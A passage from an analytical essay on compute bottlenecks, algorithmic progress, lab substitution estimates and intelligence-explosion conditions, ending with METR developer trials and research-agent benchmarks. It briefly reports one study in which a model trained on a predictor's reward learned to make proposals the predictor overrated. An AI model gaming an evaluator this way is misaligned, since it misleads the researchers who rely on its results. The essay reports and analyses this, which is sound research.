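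Two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the gain that the study can explain. The total gain of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than Ho's estimate, and it depends on a very long extrapolation, since none of the experiments used much more than 10¹⁸ operations. If the result at 10¹⁶ operations stayed the same but the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would fall to 485. If the gap were 25% larger, the total would rise to 35,860. The LSTM may also look worse than it should, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. Even so, the two changes accounted for most of the gain in every variation the team tried, so the evidence that scale matters is stronger than the evidence for the exact total.

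In Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), James Tillman uses figures from an earlier version of the study to consider a lab that can't buy more chips. On those figures, efficiency rose 21,400-fold with the actual growth in compute, but would have risen 155-fold if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. At that fixed scale, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven, and most of that slower progress would have come from the transformer.

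This supports the compute-bound view. Much of what looked like a steady flow of discoveries was one discovery that became more valuable each year because labs trained larger models. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to gain about 63% in efficiency a year when measured against an LSTM, but its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays constant at a factor of two. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, takes this as a reason to think that existing estimates of $r$, the return on research effort, are too high.

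But the evidence is about training compute. It shows that labs needed large runs to benefit from the transformer, not that they needed large experiments to discover it.

### What small models reveal about multi-query attention

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts seven innovations into two groups. It classes the transformer, mixture-of-experts, sparse attention and multi-query attention as compute-dependent, and layer normalisation, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention as compute-independent. From published results, it estimates that the transformer multiplied efficiency by 20 to 50, while layer normalisation and rotary embeddings each multiplied it by only about 1.7.

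They then trained small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 with and without most of these techniques. A multiplier below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
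| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Multi-query attention shows how a small test can mislead. A transformer's attention mechanism has several "heads" that draw information from earlier tokens, and each head normally has its own keys and values, the vectors that DeepSeek's latent attention compresses. Multi-query attention makes all the heads share one set, so a model with 16 heads needs a sixteenth of the memory for them. This did considerable harm in the smaller GPT-2 but almost none in the larger one, so a researcher who tested only the smaller model would probably have dropped the idea.

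Sanderson and colleagues take this pattern as a sign of compute dependence. Yet multi-query attention never beat the ordinary version in their tests, because its benefit has little to do with training. When Noam Shazeer proposed it in 2019, he found that it cut the time to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8 in a translation model that was tiny by current standards. Anyone could also have worked out the memory saving on paper. The technique became much more useful as models grew, but a researcher could see that it worked in a small model by measuring generation speed.

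The combined multiplier of the techniques classed as compute-independent fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, although by the study's definition such techniques should give similar gains at both sizes. The short training runs may explain some of this. If the decline is real, small experiments can make a technique look better than it will be at the frontier.

Henry Josephson, who co-wrote the study, concludes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the largest advances needed a lot of compute "to develop and validate". But the study classes an innovation as compute-dependent if its main benefits appear at large scale, and allows that researchers may often discover such innovations in small experiments. Its training runs also didn't test mixture-of-experts or compare transformers with older networks, and these two changes account for the largest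 gains on its list.

Small-scale research looks more favourable when discoveries are counted. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half would still have been possible if every developer had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. But a count gives the transformer the same weight as a minor adjustment. If two changes supplied 88% of the gain, half the innovations on a list could have contributed very little.

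### Better data

All these studies concentrate on algorithms, but better training data may have contributed more. Ho's best guess is that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year, with an 80% range of two- to 50-fold. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to believe because the two algorithms are so similar. He thinks scale-dependence and data each explain part of the gain. Beren Millidge had already made the argument about data in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, pointing to the shift from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks developers care about.

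Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training models with different combinations of published designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better model designs raised it 3.7-fold. Together they raised it about 15-fold, according to the study's annual figures, rather than the 44-fold that multiplying the two gains would give. The tests were mostly easy multiple-choice questions, which may favour collections of clean educational text.

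Steven Byrnes reaches a compatible conclusion with a rougher method in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He guesses that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the learning algorithm have contributed less than a tenfold gain since 2018. He attributes much of the rest to data and to engineering that keeps chips busy. The gains from that engineering are limited and easy to count twice. If a company buys more chips and its utilisation drops from 60% to 40%, engineers who restore it to 60% have achieved a 1.5-fold improvement. An analyst who had already counted the extra chips at 60% utilisation would be counting that improvement twice by adding it.

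Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019 and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware might explain a factor of 6, better algorithms 5, optimisation 2.5 and data 8. He guessed these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

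If he is right, thousands of researchers with growing amounts of compute improved the transformer less than tenfold in about seven years, which is awkward for both views. They may have been short of compute or good ideas, but there may also have been little left to find. In that case, neither more research labour nor more experiments would help much.

Progress through data at first seems easier to automate. Patel and Han report Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could select text in many ways and train a model on each selection to see which works best. If small models were enough for these tests, abundant AI labour could speed up progress with few extra chips.

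But they may not be enough. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters most in small models, which have little room for useless text. Tillman cites a study in which filtering data helped at low compute but became harmful once there was enough compute. Some of the best data also needs inputs other than research labour. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the larger BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but only because BERT had already been trained. Other data comes from human experts. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a data shortage would slow such an explosion but not stop it.

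### Gains at scale without tests at scale

The LSTM experiments are good evidence against the claim that scale-dependent innovations need large tests. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's steeper slope in models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips, or 576 GPU hours, whereas training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million GPU hours on much faster chips.

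Labs can therefore sometimes use small runs to verify an innovation that works only at scale. A lab trains the old and new designs at several sizes, draws a line through each set of results and checks whether the lines will cross or move apart. This can reveal a promising technique even if it performs worse than the old design at every size tested. Labs use scaling laws in the same way to predict the results of a large run from small ones, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

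Gundlach and colleagues warn, however, that scale-dependent innovations may look unremarkable in small models, so limits on compute could prevent labs from discovering them as well as from using them. The team also knew in advance that the transformer was worth comparing with the LSTM. A lab with a thousand untested ideas would have to fit a scaling line for each, which takes many training runs. Just to tune the learning rate, the team tried eight values at each of 11 model sizes for every design.

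Small runs can also mislead. Kaplan's rule came from fitting lines to them, and the lines were wrong. Later studies attributed the error to the small size of the models, some uncounted parameters, and a warm-up period of fixed length at the start of training. More careful researchers could have fixed the last two without larger runs. Byrnes suggests that the correction took two years partly because the mistake hardly mattered until models grew, and partly because finding it required an expensive set of large runs.

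The 25% uncertainty in the transformer's advantage changes the estimated gain by seven- to elevenfold because the extrapolation covers about six orders of magnitude of compute. The same uncertainty changes the gain by only about a factor of two over two orders of magnitude, so a lab could make much safer predictions from runs a hundredth the size of its final one. Suppose it used nine times as much compute on these tests as on the final run, which is close to OpenAI's overall ratio of other R&D compute to final-run compute. It could then run about 900 tests, which is a lot for a human team but very few for a million AI researchers.

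Josephson's answer to Davidson's case for small experiments is roughly that "small" now means something very different at a leading lab. An experiment on hundreds of H100s is small next to GPT-4's training, but enormous by the standards of a few years ago. If mid-sized runs like these are necessary, compute still limits research, though much less severely than if every test had to be near frontier scale.

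Some innovations are harder to test at small scale. A model that almost never succeeds, for instance, learns nothing from reinforcement learning. Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it. A lab therefore needs a capable model before it can see any effect, although it can then run many experiments on that model without repeating its pre-training. Promising ideas can also fail as models grow. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as describing many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

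Scale can also make up for poor research judgement. Tillman imagines that nobody invented the transformer until 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat an LSTM by perhaps a hundredfold, so researchers would be unlikely to miss the improvement. Similarly, many innovations that can't be detected today might become detectable in an intelligence explosion that began with much larger computers. Past scale-dependence is therefore evidence that progress on a fixed stock of chips would have been slower, but it is weaker evidence about how much progress a very large fixed stock would allow.

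### Predicting experiments with language models

A lab could also save compute by predicting which ideas will work before testing them. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si et al., 2025) tested whether models could pick the better-performing of two ideas from published papers. GPT-4.1 did about as well as chance without training for the task. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with access to related papers, it picked the better idea 77% of the time.

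On 45 pairs from language research, the system got 64.4% right and a majority vote of five experts got 48.9%, a difference of only seven pairs. It scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished ideas, which is probably a better guide to its value for new research. A lab that could test only one idea from each pair would use the system to pick the better one about 64 times in a hundred, instead of 50 by chance. That 28% increase would be useful, but it would not remove a serious compute bottleneck. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) found in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* that small models trained for this kind of task could match or beat frontier models, but they had not yet shown how much this would help people generate and select ideas.

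*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the savings more directly. It gave language models the first fifth of a training run and asked them to predict the rest. Using their predictions to stop unpromising pre-training runs found a nearly optimal setting with 34% to 43% less compute than continuing whichever runs were ahead at that point. But no method could reliably identify runs that would later fail.

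Models predict the outcomes of experiments more accurately when they are given results from past ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 experiments that had used about 172,000 H100 hours, and asked models to rank changes they had not seen. Across five research settings, the average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.51 without past results and 0.77 with them. In one setting, raising the model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving the low-effort model past results raised it to 0.89.

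That comparison is some of the clearest evidence on how thinking and experiments interact. Extra thinking was a poor substitute for data, but data from old experiments could replace some new ones. Records from other models also helped. When a model chose 24 experiments over eight rounds, records from the same setting increased the best improvement it found by 15.8%, and records from elsewhere by 11.6%.

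Predictions can replace a much larger share of experiments when a lab needs many rough estimates. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to propose better training recipes, using another model's predictions as the reward. The process scored about 24,600 proposals with 200 real training runs. When tested, the trained model's proposals produced a larger average gain than those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, though 39% of its proposals for ordinary language models made them worse.

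The predictions stayed useful only because the team kept running experiments. Without new results, the predictor's accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72% to 37%, worse than chance, as the model learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated. When the team regularly tested the highest-rated proposals and gave the predictor the results, accuracy ended at 61%. A lab that used far more AI labour to search for ideas would face the same problem, because a wider search finds more proposals that the predictor overrates.

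Ted Moskovitz, who leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, describes experiments as a way to reduce uncertainty before committing to a large run. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* (2026), he said the company's Mythos model had better research taste than its predecessors but was still "not as good as your average researcher", perhaps meaning the average at Anthropic. According to Anthropic figures cited in the article, the company's models choose the better next research step about 64% of the time, up from 51% the previous November.

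None of these studies tests whether a lab can use results from small models to predict which changes will help a frontier model, which is the prediction that would matter most. The pre-training experiments that Wang and colleagues used all involved models with 100 to 190 million parameters. Leading labs are better placed to try this kind of prediction because they have years of unpublished results at many scales. If it works, they will need fewer new experiments, but the first to benefit will be the companies that already had enough compute to produce those results.

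## Staff, wages and research compute at four labs, 2014 to 2024

Labs' purchases also provide evidence about whether researchers can replace experiments. Chips have become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers can replace each other, a lab should now buy much more compute for each person it employs. If each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, the lab should buy no more per person than before and spend less on it.

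Whitfill and Wu used this reasoning to make the first estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution, from AI labs' own data. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. DeepMind supplies 2014 to 2024, OpenAI 2016 to 2024, Anthropic 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek 2023 and 2024. (Those dates add up to only 25, so a couple of observations must come from outside them.)

### From prices to σ

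A lab that wants a given amount of research effort as cheaply as possible will move money between staff and chips until the last dollar spent on either adds the same amount of effort. With the production function given earlier, that happens when

$$\frac{w}{p}=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\left(\frac{K}{H}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

Here $w$ is the wage, $p$ is the price of a unit of compute, $K$ is research compute and $H$ is the number of human researchers. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives an equation for a straight line:

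$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}+\sigma\ln\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

The last term is a constant, so σ is the slope of the line relating compute per researcher to the relative price of researchers. Whitfill and Wu gave each lab its own intercept, so permanent differences between labs don't affect the slope. The next table shows what the equation predicts if the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages.

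| σ | Compute per researcher | Spending on compute relative to wages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | falls to a tenth |
| 0.71 | 5 times as much | falls by about half |
| 1 | 10 times as much | unchanged |
| 2.58 | 380 times as much | 38 times as much |

The right-hand column is easier to check against experience. When σ is below 1, a lab should spend a smaller share of its budget on compute as chips get cheaper, but the labs have spent a larger share.

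### Two models with opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ at 2.58 when they use raw compute as the input. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 once they allow for the guesswork in their data. This estimate implies that research labour is a very good substitute for compute.

Their other model starts from the worry that experiments have to grow along with the models they are meant to improve. It replaces $K$ with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run:

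$$E=x\,\frac{K}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

The factor $x$ allows for smaller tests. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth the size of a frontier one, $x$ is 1,000. An experiment then costs $pK_{\text{train}}/x$, which has risen faster than wages because training runs have grown so quickly. Working through the same steps adds a term for training compute:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}+(1-\sigma)\ln K_{\text{train}}$$

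This time σ is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after accounting for the guesswork. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Labs kept paying for experiments as the price rose, much as buyers do when they have no substitute.

The two answers survive most of the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran (standard errors in brackets).

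| Data or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute priced differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate changes in labour costs | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

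Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar throughout, which is generous to the raw-compute model. Pricing compute differently lowers that model's σ from above 1 to 0.89, and the data from 2020 onwards can't rule out 1 either.

### When progress would explode

It matters which side of 1 σ falls on because of the way Whitfill and Wu model the improvement of algorithms:

$$\dot A=\theta A^{\phi}F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

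$A$ is the quality of a lab's algorithms, $\dot A$ is the rate at which it improves, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. When φ is below 1, each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the waste when many people work at once. Once AI systems can do everything a researcher does, better algorithms let a lab run more of them on the same chips, so $L$ grows with $A$ while $K$ stays fixed.

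| σ | Research effort as $A$ grows | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | grows in proportion to $A$ | φ + λ > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | grows in proportion to $A^{1-\gamma}$ | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Below 1 | levels off at a ceiling | φ > 1 |

Suppose φ is 0.5, λ is 0.75 and compute has a weight of two thirds. Progress explodes if the relevant sum exceeds 1. When σ is above 1, the sum is φ + λ, or 1.25, so progress explodes. When σ is exactly 1, the sum is φ + λ/3, or 0.75, so progress gradually slows. When σ is below 1, only φ counts, and 0.5 is well short of the threshold.

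These conditions describe what happens eventually, and they make the threshold at σ = 1 look more important than it would be in practice. With equal weights and σ at 0.99, research could speed up by a factor of about 6 × 10²⁹ before reaching its ceiling, so the ceiling would hardly matter. With σ at 0.89, the maximum speedup is a factor of about 325, or 30 if compute has a weight of two thirds.

Davidson, in Forethought's post on compute bottlenecks, raises an objection that changes the conditions. More efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so both inputs to $F$ grow with $A$, effort grows in proportion, and the condition becomes φ + λ > 1 whatever the value of σ. The argument fails, for the reason given earlier, if the experiments have to be near the frontier. A lab might get round that by holding its frontier models at one level of capability for a while and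 testing on versions of them that need less and less compute. So the choice between the two models matters even more than the σ each produces.

### Research compute that nobody measured

The data can't settle that choice. Whitfill and Wu had only one ratio to estimate research compute from. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to all four labs in every year, dividing Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for each lab's released models by three.

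An error in the ratio would be harmless if it were the same factor everywhere, because the intercepts would absorb it, but even the 2024 ratio is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a share of about 10% for OpenAI's final training runs, which implies a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in what each source counts as training. Still, if two estimates for the same lab in the same year can differ 27-fold, nobody knows how the ratio changed over a decade.

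Estimating research compute as a third of training compute seriously undermines the near-frontier model. The model was built to study the number of near-frontier experiments, which it measures by dividing research compute by training compute, so in this data the number is always a third. Whitfill and Wu say in a footnote that the near-frontier model's estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

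Putting the assumption into the regression shows what it measures:

$$\ln K_{\text{train}}-\ln 3-\ln H=\text{constant}+\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}+(1-\sigma)\ln K_{\text{train}}$$

Training compute is now on both sides of the regression. Because the right side already controls for it, including it on the left doesn't affect the coefficient of $w/p$, which reflects only changes in headcount. The coefficient of −0.10 means that, at a given level of training compute and after allowing for differences between labs, a 10% rise in wages relative to compute prices went with about 1% more staff. These staff aren't all researchers, because the headcounts come from the data company PitchBook and include operations and product staff.

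Whitfill and Wu note that if the raw-compute model were right, adding training compute as a control shouldn't change σ, but it changed σ enormously. This would be a good test if the measurements were independent. Here, though, training compute is both the control and the numerator of the dependent variable, so any noise in the compute figures enters both sides and would shift the coefficient even if the raw-compute model were correct.

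A made-up example gives some idea of how far off the near-frontier estimate could be. Suppose an experiment became 10,000 times as expensive relative to wages while a lab's staff grew tenfold. If the number of experiments the lab could run stayed constant, experiments per researcher fell tenfold and σ is 0.25. If it could run ten times as many, σ is 0, and if it could run only a tenth as many, σ is 0.5. The number of experiments would have to fall a thousandfold for σ to reach 1. A value below 1 is therefore fairly robust to errors in the count, provided that research needs near-frontier experiments, as the regression assumes.

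The raw-compute estimate of 2.58 is no more reliable. Given how the figures were constructed, it is the rate at which training compute per employee rose as compute got cheaper, but labs also had reason to buy more compute because bigger models worked better. A lab that decided in 2020 to spend billions on larger models would produce the same steep line even if its researchers couldn't replace a single experiment. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that growth in training compute explains much of the variation in their data.

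The method also assumes that labs can hire as many people as they want at the going wage. A lab that is doubling its staff every year may want more researchers than it can recruit and train, and it will then have more compute per researcher than it would choose based on prices alone.

### Estimates of the return to research

The regression does not measure what the labs discovered. The usual quantity for that is $r$, the return on research effort, which equals λ/(1 − φ) in Whitfill and Wu's notation. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated $r$ in two ways for their article on why the debate needs experiments.

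They began by using the number of published papers as a stand-in for research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. This produced the central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 mentioned earlier. Paper counts miss ideas that cross between fields. For example, transformers rely on residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision research.

The other calculation uses OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT, which in logarithmic terms was 1.3 a year for compute spending and 0.85 for staff, and sets it against growth of 1.1 in software efficiency (a threefold gain). To combine compute and staff, Ho and Whitfill needed a weight for each. If a lab spends its money efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals its effect on output, so they looked at OpenAI's spending in 2024. It paid about $700 million in salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which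 gives compute a share of 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their equity and a broader set of R&D spending, gives about 75%. They settled on 67%:

$$r=\frac{1.1}{0.67\times1.3+0.33\times0.85}\approx 0.96$$

That is the return when compute and staff grow together. If only labour grows and σ = 1, the return is a third as large, because labour has a weight of one-third. The paper-based estimates then fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the OpenAI estimate falls to 0.3.

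The cut doesn't apply if, as Davidson argues, software that needs less compute reduces the compute needed for experiments in proportion, because both inputs then grow. The estimate of $r$ may also be too low, because labs draw on academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academia would mean that slower growth in effort produced the same gains.

The estimated return depends even more on the figure used for software progress. Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1, with research effort and software efficiency both tripling each year. They also list estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold a year at small scale to tenfold a year when everything from data to post-training is included. Combined with their figure for research effort, these estimates give a return of anywhere from 0.4 to 2.1.

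Tadepalli estimates the key return in his model at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than any other input. The model leaves out experiments. Including them with a two-thirds weight at σ = 1 would reduce his estimate to 0.36 and even the top of the interval to 0.84.

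A more direct test would be whether headcount or compute better predicts how much a lab improves its software. Existing trends cannot answer this. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of two- to threefold a year in frontier labs' staff and about 3.3-fold a year in the total stock of AI chips, and they use an estimate that software efficiency tripled each year. Assuming that only staff matter gives a return of about 1.2, while assuming that only compute matters gives 0.9, and both assumptions fit the record well. Distinguishing between them would require data from labs whose staff and compute grew at very different rates, and a measure of each lab's own discoveries.

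The budget shares suggest that compute matters more than staff. With a two-thirds weight on compute, doubling research compute speeds up research by about 59%, and doubling staff speeds it up by 26%. But this estimate is based on what OpenAI chose to buy, so it will be wrong if the company's managers misjudged the value of an extra researcher or couldn't find enough good ones.

### Would researchers with an abacus have looked bottlenecked?

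A commenter on Forethought's post objects to the whole approach by imagining a lab with today's chips and a single researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times more slowly than a typical employee. Using the formula with σ at 0.71, Bob could conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make his research only a few times faster. Yet real labs already work much faster than Bob, with nothing like billions of superintelligences. Similarly, a full staff of researchers whose only computer was an abacus could conclude that modern GPUs would barely help them.

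Both cases apply the formula to current conditions with equal weights on compute and labour, which assumes that the two happen to be in balance. The commenter thinks that would be an astonishing coincidence, because they have grown at such different rates. Compute for AI experiments has increased by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, while labour has increased by three or perhaps four.

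Suppose σ = 0.71 and compute and labour are in balance today. At a time when there was 10⁸ times less compute and 10³·⁵ times less labour, doubling the number of researchers would then have sped up research by about 1%. If the inputs were in balance in 2012 instead, doubling today's compute would speed up research by 1%, which makes it hard to understand why the labs want so many chips. Unlimited labour would make research at most 5.7 times faster if the inputs are in balance today, and at most about 33,000 times faster if they were in balance in 2012.

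Another commenter replied that compute per researcher should have risen anyway, since compute got so much cheaper. That is true, but the size of the increase matters. For compute per researcher to rise by a factor of 10⁴·⁵, the price of compute relative to wages would have had to fall by a factor of about two million if σ = 0.71, but only about 55 if σ = 2.58. The increase therefore fits high substitution better, though, as noted earlier, labs may have bought all that compute because larger models were worth having.

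Davidson found the objection compelling against the simple formula, and it made him more confident that σ is above 0.83 if raw compute is the right input. He thinks the objection is much weaker if the input is the number of near-frontier experiments. That number has probably shrunk a little over the decade, while labour has grown perhaps a hundredfold, or tenfold after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. At σ = 0.71, a tenfold shift would make experiments scarcer without making researchers useless, which he considers roughly realistic. Using near-frontier experiments as the input also explains why labs keep spending more on compute, because they need more of it to run the same number of these experiments.

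The commenter also gives a case that is harder for that version to explain. If a company had OpenAI's chips but was staffed by aliens who thought ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher was only as good as OpenAI's median one, it would presumably make progress about ten times more slowly. By symmetry, a staff that thought ten times faster than OpenAI's, with everyone as good as OpenAI's best researcher, should make progress about ten times faster. If better researchers could add only a little, the returns would have to run out, by coincidence, at the level of the people OpenAI employs.

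Under the near-frontier model, the aliens would gain nothing from more compute because they already have more experiments than they can use. Davidson doubts this, since they could spend the extra compute on automated searches through network designs or run every test at large scale. He points out that evolution produced intelligence through a vast number of trials and almost no thought. He considers this probably the best argument against the near-frontier version, though not a decisive one.

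### Doing without a constant elasticity

The abacus and the aliens are objections to the formula's assumptions that the two inputs are symmetric and that σ stays fixed however much they change. A defender of the compute bottleneck needs neither assumption. The commenter suggests an asymmetric alternative in which extra compute always helps, while extra labour multiplies progress only up to a limit that hardly depends on the amount of compute. At some point nobody can improve the design of an experiment, and a lab with more chips just runs a bigger one. This still limits the gains from AI researchers, but it doesn't imply that GPUs would be wasted on people who had only an abacus. The commenter admits that it has the odd implication that further labour becomes worthless if compute and labour grow in step for long enough.

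Davidson also considers the possibility that gains shrink steeply once a lab has enough people, because researchers can run only so many experiments one after another. He isn't convinced that this is a hard limit. The same limit in other sciences would have made it pointless to expand research beyond a certain size, and he says that has never happened.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing a curve at all. Their group includes both Whitfill and Wu, and they call the 2025 estimates of substitutability inconclusive. They argue that what matters for whether progress is accelerating now is the slope at the current point, meaning how much research effort rises when models become slightly more capable. The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

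$$\text{return to research}\times\frac{\%\text{ change in effort}}{\%\text{ change in capability}}\times\frac{\%\text{ change in capability}}{\%\text{ change in efficiency}}>1$$

They take the return to be 1 and estimate the last factor at 6.5, using Epoch AI's capability index on an exponential scale. Effort then has to rise by at least 15% for each extra point on the index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound increase of 9% a point, well below the 15% threshold.

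Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimate the benefit, and they note that speeding up people's tasks raises total research effort by a smaller proportion, because people are only one input. With a one-third weight on labour and σ = 1, the fourfold gain would amount to about 3% a point. But both figures are averages over more than a year in which the models became more useful, so the latest points may have brought much larger gains than the early ones.

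The method can be applied today without a value for σ, but forecasting requires one. If experiments strongly complement labour, the slope will fall as AI labour becomes abundant, and any acceleration that has begun will fade. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and employs them both, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

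Cunningham and colleagues also list data that labs could publish to improve these estimates. Randomised experiments inside labs would be the most informative and the most expensive. Labs could much more cheaply release yearly figures for experimental compute and headcounts that separate researchers from other staff. Whitfill and Wu could then use these figures to rerun their near-frontier regression on a count of experiments that actually varies.

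## Measured speed-ups from AI coding tools and research agents

METR's two trials on open-source software developers are the closest thing outside the labs to a randomised experiment on AI research. The developers' work corresponds to the coding part of research and doesn't require a cluster of chips, so the trials measure how much AI speeds up coding when compute isn't a constraint.

### Developers with and without AI

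The first trial ran from February to June 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The models they used are long out of date, but their misjudgment is still a good reason to be wary of self-reports, including the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in 2026.

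METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

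An 18% cut in time makes a developer about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Other developers ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so it was hard for them to tell how long a task had taken.

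The first trial had some of the same problems. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant described holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) estimates how much this selection matters. The overall speed-up in the follow-up was 6%, and adjusting it with assumptions that deliberately favour AI raises it to about 20%. That is still far below the doubling or quadrupling that people report, though the adjustment can't fix the timing problem for developers who run many agents. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

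### Agents that do the research alone

Tests of agents working without people avoid the problem of unwilling participants. RE-Bench, an early example from 2024, is a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks that human experts also attempted. According to METR (2026), agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

METR compares research to picking apples to explain why an agent can beat a person for $1,000 without a second run doubling the gain. An agent that can reach only the low branches soon picks all the apples there, and a second copy can reach only the same branches. If research works this way, more AI labour would eventually stop helping, even in a lab with unlimited chips.

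*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a more realistic job. Each agent received a small base model, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, and had ten hours on one H100 chip to raise the model's score on a single benchmark as much as possible. The agent had to find its own data and write its own training code. The tests used four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

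The best agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own instruction-trained versions scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format, since showing the base models a few examples raised their score to 18.1%. Agents beat the developers on some narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% at calling software functions, compared with 67% for Google's version, which also had to be good at many other things.

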